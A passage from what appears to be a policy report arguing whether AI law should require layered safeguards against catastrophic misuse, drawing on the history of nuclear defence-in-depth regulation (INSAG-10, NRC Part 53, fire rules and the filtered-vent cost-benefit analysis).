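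The second layer's rating could be wrong too, but this matters less if the rating is modest. A layer rated as missing 10% of cases can be at most ten times worse than its rating, because it can't miss more than 100%. A filter rated as missing one in 1,000 could be a thousand times worse. A mediocre safeguard with a modest rating can therefore be a good complement to an impressive one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If the chance of a wrong rating were one in 100, the single filter's expected failure rate would be about 0.002, or twice the rating. Nobody has established the right figure for AI tests, but evidence from other fields makes both figures believable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that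 some people feared could destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes.

The filter may also be better than its rating, but this possibility lowers the expected failure rate less than the possibility of a worse filter raises it. Ord and colleagues point out that when an estimate is already very low, almost any other value is higher. If the 10% chance were instead a chance that the filter never fails, the expected rate would fall only from 0.001 to 0.0009.

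A more serious limit is that the argument applies only to safeguards with very good ratings. Attackers still often get past models' protections, and a developer with protection that weak needs another layer whether or not the rating is accurate. Doubt about ratings will matter more as filters improve, which is also when developers will be most tempted to rely on a single filter.

### Failure paths that nobody has listed

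Complexity makes this doubt worse, because testers can't rate a safeguard against a failure they haven't imagined. Kolt and colleagues describe how a power cut can bring down the internet, which can then cause further power cuts. They expect similar chains of events as companies connect AI agents to financial markets and essential services. A layer that limits harm whatever its cause is especially useful against unforeseen failures. For example, a delay on large payments gives a bank time to stop a theft even if nobody foresaw how the agent would come to make one.

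Complexity also hides failure paths from the people who write the rules. American reactor regulation, for example, relied for years on layers that engineers had chosen by experience and judgement, one subsystem at a time. The engineers overlooked the interfacing-systems accident, in which the reactor's high-pressure coolant breaks into a connected low-pressure system and can escape outside the containment building. Regulators recognised the danger only after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed plants as whole systems.

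That history is a good reason to analyse a system before deciding where its layers should go, but not to rely on the analysis alone. Commissioner McGaffigan's marked-up draft of the NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) identifies incompleteness as the main weakness of risk analysis, since analysts can't identify every threat. The draft credits the older approach with caution, which it sums up in the question "what if we are wrong". Even after analysis has been used to find gaps between layers, the layers offer some protection against whatever it missed.

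### Who suffers and who pays

Uncertainty and complexity give a careful developer reason to want layers, but a legal requirement needs further justification. One possible reason is that other people would suffer most of the harm. A reactor's owners have a financial reason to protect the core, but the containment building mainly protects the neighbours, so an owner who thought only of profit would spend too little on it. Similarly, an AI company has commercial reasons to stop its model from insulting customers, but the victims of a biological attack might never have used the model.

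Economists would object that the law should make companies liable for harm instead of requiring layers. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose the cheapest effective precautions without officials specifying them. Liability works well for ordinary damage, but it fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, because bankruptcy caps what the company can lose, or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model. The worst AI harms could meet both conditions.

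People who bear a risk without choosing it may also want a say in how much protection they get. In *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (2000), two of the NRC's advisory committees suggested asking whether safety measures would "gain stakeholder acceptance", as well as whether they would reduce risk enough. They also said the number of protective measures at a facility should depend partly on the need to build trust. The value of public acceptance is a reason to consult people, but a weak reason to require any particular safeguard, since a useless layer may reassure them.

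Competition provides a more direct argument for making layers compulsory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so voluntary commitments tend to erode. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an implied commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's main justification was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and conclude that by this logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

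Anthropic's experience is also the best evidence against the competition argument. The company introduced its present safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost and without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since built similar filters. In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies went further and endorsed slower development, even at a cost, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company didn't need to wait for legislation to address safety.

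Competition hasn't stopped the leading companies from adding filters they can afford, so it is a stronger reason to compel companies that haven't added them and to require much more expensive safeguards. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and notes that the companies' proposals depend partly on government regulation. But a law can't make companies do what none of them can do. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. A national law would also leave foreign rivals free to undercut the companies it covered.

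### Structuralists and rationalists

Someone who accepts all these reasons still has to decide how much protection to require. American reactor regulators had the same problem. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described two schools of thought. An attached paper by three committee members and a senior fellow called them structuralist and rationalist.

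Structuralists require layers as part of any sound design. They ask of each protection, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?", and require something to deal with that failure. A reactor must therefore have a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely anyone is to need them.

Rationalists begin with a risk analysis. They decide how much risk is acceptable, calculate whether the design meets that limit, and then look at what the calculation leaves out or estimates badly. They require layers only to make up for those weaknesses.

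Rationalists and structuralists could disagree about whether a reactor needs a containment building. The advisers' letter of 2000 describes a working standard that allows core damage once in 10,000 years of operation and containment failure in one of ten such accidents, which together allow one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. If engineers could show, with very little uncertainty, that core damage itself would happen less than once in 100,000 years, a rationalist could accept a reactor without a containment building, while a structuralist would still require one. The advisers called going without one "conceivable" in that case.

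A structuralist would ask the developer with one filter what happens when the filter fails. If the developer answered that staff would notice and close the account, the structuralist would ask what happens if they don't. At a minimum, the developer would end up with one layer that prevents harm and another that limits it. A company that wanted to publish the weights of a dangerous model might be unable to comply, because it can't shut down other people's copies.

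A rationalist can't calculate whether the same developer needs another safeguard, since there is no agreed limit on how often dangerous requests may succeed and nobody knows the failure rate against a determined attacker. The advisory committee faced a smaller version of this problem with fires in nuclear plants. Risk analyses at the time ignored smoke damage, so the committee was prepared to demand smoke barriers without calculating their value. Where the analysis has gaps, a rationalist prescribes layers much as a structuralist does. AI risk analysis has gaps in most of the areas that matter for catastrophic misuse, so for now both schools would probably tell the developer to add a second safeguard.

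The rationalist and the structuralist would disagree once measurement improved. Suppose the law allowed an expected failure rate of up to 0.002. The filter with the doubtful rating has an expected rate of 0.0109, so a rationalist would require something more. If years of testing then reduced the chance of a wrong rating from 10% to 0.1%, the expected rate would fall to 0.0011, and the rationalist would no longer insist on a second layer. The structuralist would still insist on one, because that requirement never depended on the failure rate. The NRC's current glossary definition is structuralist in this sense, because under it operators should not rely exclusively on any single layer, "no matter how robust".

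In 2000, nuclear advisers recommended relaxing protection in this way. They thought defence in depth could be "minimal" for many industrial and medical uses of radioactive material, because there was enough accident data to estimate the risks with confidence. An AI equivalent might be a chatbot that handles refunds, where a company can count thousands of mistakes and work out what they cost, but nobody will ever have comparable data on biological attacks.

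Adding layers is also only one way to satisfy a rationalist. Drouin and colleagues describe a 2002 proposal by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, for reactors whose risk remained too uncertain. The operator could manage the risk through its procedures, monitor performance more closely, widen the safety margins, or add redundancy or diversity. Under a similar rule, the developer could test its filter more thoroughly, although the earlier table suggests it would need an enormous amount of testing to match a second layer.

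The rationalist approach rewards developers for finding out how their systems fail, which is a considerable advantage in a young field. But it also lets a company use evidence it produced itself to argue that it should be excused from a duty. The structuralist approach is harder to evade, but its requirements can remain in force after they stop being useful. The advisory committee wrote its 1999 letter partly because officials had used "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to avoid changes that the risk analyses supported. Concerns about defense in depth had delayed requirements for software-based control systems, among other things.

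Neither school provides a way to tell when a system has enough layers. The attached paper acknowledges this and concludes that informed people have to discuss the risks and agree. It expects rationalism to provide the better foundation eventually, but recommends a compromise in the meantime, in which regulators require a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, and use risk analysis to decide the details. That compromise suits AI better than either school alone because it requires some protection against the failure of the main safeguard while knowledge is poor, and leaves the choice of safeguard open to revision.

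### The case for leaving layers as advice

Opponents of a mandate can accept much of this and still prefer voluntary guidance. Some of their objections would rule out any legal duty, but careful drafting would resolve others.

One objection is that the science is too young to fix in law. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. A 2023 law requiring filters on questions and answers might have been no use for an agent that makes payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that for generative systems "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Mistakes in law also tend to last. The 1999 paper observed that nuclear regulators had responded less vigorously when analysis showed that a rule was unnecessary than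 when it showed that a plant was unsafe.

This objection is strong against a law that names particular devices but weaker against a general duty, because not knowing which safeguards work is a reason to have more than one. Kolt and colleagues recommend open-ended standards over detailed rules that try to anticipate everything, along with ways to revise the standards as knowledge improves. Voluntary policies have also served as trials for legislation. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they have already informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. Some early requirements would still be wasteful, and supporters of a mandate should count that among its drawbacks.

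Another objection is that safety depends on results, so the law should not dictate how a developer achieves them. Where a regulator can measure the results and tolerate a few failures while doing so, the objection is right, and it counts against any duty to have layers. For example, the law need not require two safeguards against a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. But according to the draft that McGaffigan marked up, regulators can't always set objective criteria for performance, and rules based on results are then not feasible. Catastrophic misuse is such a case, at least for now, because regulators can't wait for disasters to measure safety, and staged attacks miss some weaknesses. The objection therefore limits which systems a mandate should cover, but it doesn't rule out a mandate for the most dangerous ones.

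Some critics would rather build one very strong safeguard than several layers. Dung and Mai call this the "unitary model" of AI safety and reject it because no single technique guarantees enough safety. That judgement is about current techniques, so a rationalist would have to reconsider if someone produced a safeguard whose reliability was beyond serious doubt. A structuralist could still insist on layers, but that position looks hard to defend in such a case, because the second layer would cost money and remove almost no risk.

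Limiting capability is a more attractive alternative, because a model with no information about pathogens can't reveal how to make one, however clever the attacker. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (November 2026), proposes a broader limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But a capability limit only works if developers can tell when a model has reached it, and Anthropic found that it could not say whether models approaching its thresholds had passed them. A limit based on a doubtful measurement has the same problem as a filter with a doubtful rating. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal would also require safeguards before each step up in capability. A sensible duty would count a capability limit as one of the layers and exempt models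 that clearly lack the dangerous ability.

The hardest objection to answer is that a legal duty would produce paperwork and false comfort. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by the researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy, under which the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Both problems arose under voluntary policies, so a law would not create them, but the threat of a fine could strengthen the temptation.

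Better drafting partly answers the objection that companies could comply only on paper. Robert Bernero told the NRC's advisers in 2000 that defence in depth is "not a formula for adequate protection", and a regulator that merely counted layers would be treating it as one. A rule that required testers to attack the whole system would be harder to satisfy on paper. But if the regulator lacks the staff and access to check those tests, the objection applies to any rule, however well drafted. Official approval would then make weak safeguards look more trustworthy than a company's own promises would.

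Access for outside inspectors may be getting easier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could monitor its safety practices, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Inspectors with such access could find out whether a second layer works, which they could not do from the company's published reports.

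## How nuclear regulators made layered safety compulsory

Reactor designers used several lines of protection before any law required it. Nuclear regulators have since made layering compulsory, but they have never settled how much is enough. Their rules range from lists of systems that must keep working when a part fails to a general ban on relying on a single safeguard.

### Five levels of defence

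The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, wrote the standard description of layers in a nuclear plant. Its report, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1996), better known as INSAG-10, divides protection into five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
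| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Wide safety margins and well-trained operators |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Control and surveillance systems | Automatic limits on reactor power |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems and accident procedures | Emergency cooling after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse, and limit its effects | Extra equipment and accident management | Pumping in fresh water from any available source |
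| 5 | Protect people after a large release of radiation | Emergency response outside the plant | Shelter, evacuation and food controls |

Early reactors generally had only the first three levels. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and research into severe accidents led engineers to prepare for events worse than those they had designed for. The panel puts prevention first because a plant becomes harder to predict once it leaves normal operation. But operators must not use accident management to excuse a faulty design, or drop emergency plans because the earlier levels look strong.

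The levels should be independent, but a single fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. That happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment that several levels depended on.

For a few failures, engineers cannot provide independent levels. If the steel vessel around the core burst suddenly, for example, the later levels might not be enough. INSAG-10 allows for such cases with extra precautions in design and operation, such as careful choice of materials, regular inspections and wider margins. Legislators would face the same problem with published model weights. They could accept extra precautions before release, or treat the missing levels as a reason against release.

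Independent levels also make safety easier to check. According to INSAG-10, each of several independent levels needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can observe how often it fails. To show with 95% confidence that a single level fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Two independent levels that each fail less than once in 100 demands would together meet the same target, and each needs only about 300 such tests. But testing the levels separately cannot prove that they are independent.

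### From advice to "shall"

INSAG-10 is advice, but the IAEA's design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, is worded more firmly. Its Requirement 7 begins, "The design of a nuclear power plant shall incorporate defence in depth." It adds that the levels shall be independent "as far as is practicable". More detailed paragraphs require several physical barriers against a release, more than one way of performing each basic safety function, and automatic systems that reduce the need for operators to act in the first moments of a fault.

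The standard also prohibits operators from using the remaining levels to justify continued operation when one is missing. They must keep all levels available and justify any relaxation for a particular mode of operation. An AI developer under such a rule could not switch off its output filter during a busy week on the grounds that the input filter was still working.

The words "as far as is practicable" are open to dispute, and the standard is less strict for older plants. Their owners may be unable to meet every requirement, but they are expected to compare their designs with the current standard and look for reasonably practicable improvements. After Fukushima the IAEA reviewed its requirements and found no significant weaknesses, so its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) contains only a small set of amendments. Training slides from the IAEA (2024) emphasise independence between levels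 3 and 4, so that the equipment for dealing with a melting core does not depend on the safety systems that have just failed.

IAEA standards, including requirements worded with "shall", bind the agency in its own operations and states in projects that it assists. Otherwise, they gain legal force only when a government adopts them. In the foreword to *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), the previous edition of SSR-2/1, the agency's director general only encouraged member states to use its standards. The IAEA reports that several countries have made SSR-2/1 a national regulation or used it to supplement their own rules.

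Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, obliges its parties to take appropriate steps to ensure that reactors have several reliable levels of protection, which it calls defence in depth. But the convention relies on governments to review one another's reports and does not provide for fines. The European Union's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, also requires member states to include defence in depth in their national rules, and the European Commission can take a government to court for failing to do so. Under both, a power company faces penalties only through its own country's law.

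### American rules that did not name the concept

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the General Design Criteria, which now form Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. The criteria impose defense in depth one system at a time, without using the phrase. A plant's own electrical supplies must have enough redundancy and independence to work despite a single failure. No single failure may disable the protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The criteria require diversity as well as redundancy in controlling the chain reaction. The reactor must have two independent systems for this, and they must work on different principles.

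To apply the single-failure test, a designer assumes that one component fails just when the plant needs it, then shows that the system still works. If emergency cooling needs one working pump, the plant must have at least two. Any other failures that follow from the same event count as part of the single failure. Reviewers can check a design component by component without estimating how likely each failure is.

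The test is so simple that two identical pumps can pass it even if they share an unnoticed design flaw. The commission acknowledged this problem in the introduction to the criteria, which listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which it had not yet written suitable requirements. Applicants still had to consider these failures.

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged cables serving redundant safety systems. The NRC's 1980 fire rules, Appendix R to Part 50, used the term "defense-in-depth" and required operators to prevent fires, detect and extinguish those that started, and protect the equipment needed for a safe shutdown from any that kept burning. The rules also gave inspectors ways to measure the independence of redundant systems.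 For example, operators could separate redundant cables with a three-hour fire barrier, or with 20 feet of space free of combustible material if they also installed detectors and automatic fire suppression.

AI regulators have no equivalent of the rule that keeps cables 20 feet apart. Mixing model families hardly helped in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, which weakens the case for the most obvious candidate, a rule that filters must come from different companies. Engineers knew far more about how fire spreads between cables than anyone now knows about what makes two language models miss the same request.

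The double-contingency principle began as advice in an industry standard and became law in 2000, when the NRC wrote it into Part 70, which covers plants that handle fissile material. The definition in Part 70 still uses the word "should", but under section 70.64 the design of new facilities and new processes "must" provide for adherence to the principle. To follow the principle, a plant might keep uranium solution in a tank too narrow for a chain reaction and also limit the concentration. An accident would then be possible only if someone moved the solution to a wider vessel and also let the concentration rise.

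Section 70.64 also requires designs based on defense-in-depth practices. As far as practicable, designers must prefer engineered controls, such as the shape of a tank, to administrative ones, such as an instruction to the operator. This preference matters for AI because a company could otherwise meet a two-layer rule just by adding a written procedure to its existing filter.

### A separate duty against cyber attacks

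Section 73.54, which the NRC added in 2009, requires operators to protect digital systems that perform safety, security and emergency functions against attacks up to a level of threat that the NRC defines. Because it covers deliberate attacks, it comes closer to the problem of AI misuse than most reactor rules, which deal with accidents. Operators' programmes must "apply and maintain defense-in-depth protective strategies" so that they can detect, respond to and recover from an attack, which means that only trying to keep intruders out would breach the rule.

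The section leaves the arrangement of the layers to each operator, which must submit a cyber security plan for the NRC's approval. The agency's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable arrangement, with five concentric zones and the most important equipment at the centre. Data can flow outwards from the inner zones but not back in. An attacker who takes over the office network therefore can't send commands through it to the safety systems, however many attempts the attacker makes. (An infected memory stick could still carry an attack inside, so the plan must cover portable devices too.)

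Operators do not have to follow the guide, but they need the NRC's approval for any alternative. A similar arrangement could suit AI, with a short legal duty, detailed guidance that officials can revise, and a plan for each developer. It would work only if the regulator had staff who could judge the plans.

### The 2026 rule for new reactors

Part 53, which the NRC published in March 2026, states the duty to have layers more explicitly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) calls Part 53 an "optional" framework, so a company that wants to build a reactor can instead apply under the older Parts 50 and 52. But once a company holds a Part 53 licence, the duties are compulsory and the NRC can enforce them. Parts 50 and 52 have their own compulsory layers, so a company can't avoid layered safety by choosing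 the older route.

Defense in depth means including "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense" in a facility's design and operating procedures to compensate for uncertainties. As in the NRC's glossary, the facility may not rely exclusively on any one layer. The definition gives access controls, physical barriers, redundant and diverse safety functions, and emergency measures as examples, so a layer can be a procedure as well as a piece of equipment. The layers must be independent, but diversity appears only among the examples.

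Section 53.250 turns the definition into a duty, in three paragraphs that the NRC wrote for plants of any design.

**Paragraph (a)** requires every plant to have measures that provide "appropriate defense in depth". These measures must make up for uncertainties in the safety analysis, so that there is reasonable assurance that the plant will meet its safety criteria throughout its life.

**Paragraph (b)** lists uncertainties that the measures must address:

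- the state of knowledge and the limits of computer models;
- how well barriers hold back radioactive material;
- how reliably equipment and staff perform;
- how well administrative controls work, such as maintenance programmes.

**Paragraph (c)** prohibits a safety analysis from relying exclusively on "a single engineered design feature, human action, or programmatic control", however robust it is.

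A rationalist could accept paragraph (a), since it requires layers only to make up for uncertainty. Paragraph (c) is structuralist, because it applies even when very little uncertainty remains.

The ban in paragraph (c) covers three of the four groups of events that Part 53 requires a designer to study. These three are defined by frequency: events likely to happen at least once in a plant's life, unlikely events, and very unlikely ones. The ban leaves out the fourth group, design-basis accidents, which are hypothetical accidents that engineers analyse with pessimistic assumptions to decide what the main safety equipment must be able to do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) also makes defence in depth part of the safety criteria for the first three groups.

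The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter reactor safety, asked the NRC to extend the ban to design-basis accidents. The NRC (2026) refused in its replies to public comments. It explained that these accidents have a narrower role in Part 53 than in the older rules, which require designers to assume a single failure on top of each accident. Under Part 53, designers use these accidents mainly to select safety equipment and set its performance, and they control much of the remaining risk through the analysis of the other events.

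Paragraph (c) also differs from the single-failure test. For example, if a cooling system has one valve that must open, the older criteria would normally require a second. Under Part 53, one valve may be enough if the designer can prove that the fuel can tolerate the heat when the valve sticks. But a second valve might not satisfy paragraph (c) if the whole analysis still relied on that one cooling system. The outcome depends largely on what counts as a single feature, so the old difficulty of counting layers remains.

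The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted the section removed. It argued that Parts 50 and 52 had no such requirement and that the new one prescribed a means instead of a result. If the NRC kept the section, the institute wanted paragraph (c) to state that measures "may include" wider safety margins and redundant layers, which would have made layers one option among several. Two other commenters objected that the ban would apply even to an applicant who had dealt with every uncertainty in paragraphs (a) and (b).

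The NRC replied that the older rules achieve defence in depth by prescribing particular layers. Part 53 gives designers much more freedom, so without an explicit duty they could propose to prevent accidents and do nothing to limit them, or the reverse. The agency did add the word "exclusively" to paragraph (c) to match its stated intent. The NRC's reason for keeping the requirement is a good one, though the critics were right that the rule is not purely performance-based. The same reasoning applies to AI laws that avoid naming safeguards, because the more freedom a law gives developers to choose their safeguards, the more it needs a separate requirement for backups.

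Part 53 may not keep this wording for long. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations, including the older rules, within 18 months. The NRC amended the section containing the definitions on 13 April 2026, two weeks after publication, but the version in force on 20 July still defined defence in depth as above.

### How much is enough?

The word "appropriate" in paragraph (a) leaves open a question that the NRC had tried to answer after Fukushima. In July 2011, after a 90-day review, a task force of senior staff made twelve recommendations. The first was for a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" that balanced defence in depth with risk analysis. The task force saw a patchwork of rules and voluntary measures for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand. It wanted the regulations to set an appropriate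 level of defence in depth for such accidents.

The staff took more than two years to reply. Satorius (2013), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, proposed a policy statement that would define defence in depth and set out its objectives and principles, and guidance with criteria for deciding whether a plant had enough of it. The policy would use a hierarchy of levels like the IAEA's, apply only to future decisions, and take three to four years to write. Satorius expected modest safety benefits, acknowledged that the changes were not needed to keep reactors safe, and warned that the criteria might not be definitive in every case.

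Industry doubted that the effort was worthwhile. At a briefing in January 2014, Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute told the commissioners that people could argue about the definition of defence in depth "for a long, long time". He compared it to "adequate protection", the basic legal standard for reactor safety, which the NRC applies without having defined it. He was open to discussing defence in depth within a wider policy on managing risk, but not as a response to the task force.

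The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) gives the commissioners' reasons. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the agency, thought the staff would benefit from direction, but wanted the work made part of the wider policy. George Apostolakis also preferred to wait, and was disappointed that the staff's proposals fell so far short of what the task force had wanted. Kristine Svinicki voted against the proposals. She found nothing in the events at Fukushima that discredited the NRC's approach, and valued the flexibility of not having one rigid method.

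Svinicki read the staff's history of defence in depth in one sitting and found "a tremendous coherency" in it. The Commission agreed to her suggestion to republish it, and Drouin and colleagues wrote the expanded version, in which they found the agency's definitions inconsistent. Both findings can be true, because engineers may agree about what to build without agreeing on a definition. But a company facing a penalty needs to know what the regulator means, and an agency's long experience does little to help a newcomer.

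In May 2014 the Commission closed the recommendation and told the staff to reconsider the definition and criteria alongside the wider policy. McCree (2015), in *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, reported that the staff would not develop the definition or the criteria, citing limited resources and uncertain benefits. They would improve the wording of existing guidance instead. They also recommended against the wider policy statement, which the commissioners had hoped would settle the matter. Two staff members formally disagreed.

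Part 53 finally supplied a definition for plants that use it, but no criteria. The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority complained that the proposed rule described the uncertainties only vaguely. The NRC answered that paragraph (b) balanced flexibility and certainty. It also agreed to work with companies on acceptable ways to comply if they did not use the main industry method.

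Regulators could in principle calculate how much layering to require. In 1999 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said that what was missing was a limit on how much uncertainty to accept for each safety objective, and that setting it was a matter of policy. Suppose the limit were 95% confidence that a large release would happen less than once in 100,000 years. A plant with a central estimate of once in a million years would just qualify if its upper estimate, at 95% confidence, were ten times higher. If the upper estimate were thirty times higher, it would be three in 100,000 years and the plant would fail. Adding an independent layer that failed one time in ten would reduce that to three in a million, and the plant would pass. The limit would therefore determine how much layering a plant needed, but only if the analysts had captured all the uncertainty, and defence in depth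 rests on the assumption that they have not.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) offers a more modest method. Reviewers identify what could threaten the safety functions at each of the five levels, and how. This helps them find gaps, but someone still has to judge whether the protection is good enough.

### Credit for voluntary measures

The same 2013 paper reopened a dispute over companies' voluntary safeguards. Since 1999, the NRC's policy had been to accept these industry initiatives in place of regulation only for improvements beyond the minimum needed for adequate protection. The task force thought this left too much to companies, and warned that relying on such initiatives for a fundamental level of defence in depth "would leave gaps".

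Voluntary measures also affect whether the NRC writes a binding rule, because the agency generally has to show that the benefits of a new safeguard at existing plants justify its cost. If a voluntary measure already removes 90% of a risk, analysts who give it full credit can count only the remaining 10% as the benefit of a rule, which makes the rule look like poor value. If companies later neglect the measure, the risk returns and no law requires them to act.

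After Fukushima, NRC inspectors found that plants had inconsistently applied the industry's voluntary guidelines for severe accidents. Svinicki pointed out that the task force had not concluded the guidelines would have failed in an emergency. Apostolakis was more concerned that some voluntary measures had not been subject to inspection or enforcement, so the agency could not be confident the equipment and procedures would work as intended.

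The staff were divided, and some wanted to end regulatory credit for voluntary measures. Satorius recommended a compromise in which analysts would give credit only to well-documented measures that every operator was highly likely to maintain, and the NRC would check the most important ones. The argument for keeping some credit was that companies can act faster than an agency can write a rule. Macfarlane and Apostolakis supported the checks. Svinicki thought that "overseeing voluntary initiatives" was close to a contradiction in terms, and took seriously the industry's warning that operators would volunteer less if the regulator policed their voluntary measures.

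AI regulators would meet this problem when they tried to justify a mandate. The leading developers already use several safeguards by choice, so an analysis that gave full credit for those safeguards would find little benefit in requiring them. But companies can withdraw voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its implied promise to pause development. The staff's compromise would suit AI reasonably well, because it gives companies credit for safeguards that outsiders can inspect and that the company has good reason to maintain.

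The NRC can work without fixed criteria partly because its staff examine each reactor design before the plant may operate. They can question an applicant about a weak layer and withhold the licence until they are satisfied. If AI developers can release a model without a licence, they would be the first to decide what "appropriate" meant, and the regulator might not examine that decision until after an accident. An AI law that borrowed the wording of Part 53 would therefore need either a review before release or a more exact standard than nuclear regulators have written.

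## A safeguard the US nuclear regulator declined to require

A regulator must show that the law allows it to add a safety layer to plants already in operation. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent more than three years deciding whether to require filters on the emergency vents of 31 American reactors similar to the ones that melted down in Japan. The agency's staff recommended the filters in 2012, although their calculations showed a loss of nearly $15 million per reactor. By 2015 the staff had changed their minds, and the commissioners closed the matter without asking for public comment.

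### What the filters were for

The 31 are boiling-water reactors with small containments of two designs, Mark I and Mark II. If the core overheats, steam and hydrogen build up inside, and operators may have to open a vent to keep the pressure from breaking the containment. The crew at Fukushima could not get the vents to work properly. The containments failed, and hydrogen explosions destroyed three reactor buildings.

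Opening a vent after the core has melted protects the containment but also releases radioactive gas. Operators would try to send the gas through a pool of water first, which catches part of the radioactive material. A filter on the vent pipe would catch most of the rest.

These containments needed extra protection. The NRC staff's 2012 *Evaluation of Options* cites an earlier study of one Mark I plant that put the chance of containment failure after core damage at about 75%. The NRC had accepted this weakness partly because boiling-water reactors have several ways of pumping water into the core, which makes a meltdown less likely. But a long power cut can disable many of those systems at once, as one did at Fukushima.

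### What the law lets the NRC impose

The backfit rule, section 50.109 of the federal nuclear regulations, governs new requirements for plants that already have a licence. If a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the NRC can impose it and is not allowed to consider the cost. The agency used this power in March 2012 to order reliable vents at all 31 reactors. Those vents were meant to help prevent core damage, so they did not have to work after a meltdown.

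A measure that goes beyond adequate protection normally has to increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify the cost. The Commission has explained "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", but it also allows arguments that don't use numbers.

The Commission could have avoided both tests by redefining adequate protection to include filters. The staff did not base their analysis on that route, because evacuation had kept radiation doses low at Fukushima and the NRC did not consider economic damage when it decided what protection was adequate. For the first test, the agency's usual yardstick for a substantial gain was of little use, because it could not measure the benefit of a change that improves only the containment. Senior managers decided that the filters passed that test, and the staff then analyzed the costs.

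### The staff's sums

The staff compared two upgrades. A stronger vent that would still work after core damage would cost about $2 million per reactor, and the same vent with a filter would cost about $15 million. They estimated that an accident in which the upgrade mattered would happen about once every 50,000 years at each reactor.

To value the health benefit, they used the person-rem, a unit for the radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. Averaged over all years, including the great majority with no accident, people within 50 miles of a reactor faced 10.2 person-rem a year. The stronger vent would reduce this to 5.9, a saving of 4.3. The NRC valued each person-rem at $2,000 and discounted future benefits at 3% a year over the 25 years that the average licence had left:

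4.3 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ $151,000

The discount factor is about 17.6, so 25 years of benefits count as 17.6 years' worth today. The staff rounded the result to $150,000 per reactor. With a filter, the saving would be 8.2 person-rem a year, worth about $290,000 today over the 25 years.

The table adds the other costs and benefits, in thousands of dollars per reactor. For the last column, the staff assumed that accidents were ten times more likely and that each person-rem was worth $4,000.

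| | Stronger vent | Vent with filter | Vent with filter, favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 | 5,800 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 | 380 |
| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Property at the plant | 268 | 430 | 4,300 |
| Installation | −2,000 | −15,000 | −15,000 |
| Operation | not estimated | −1,100 | −1,100 |
| NRC's costs | −27 | −27 | −27 |
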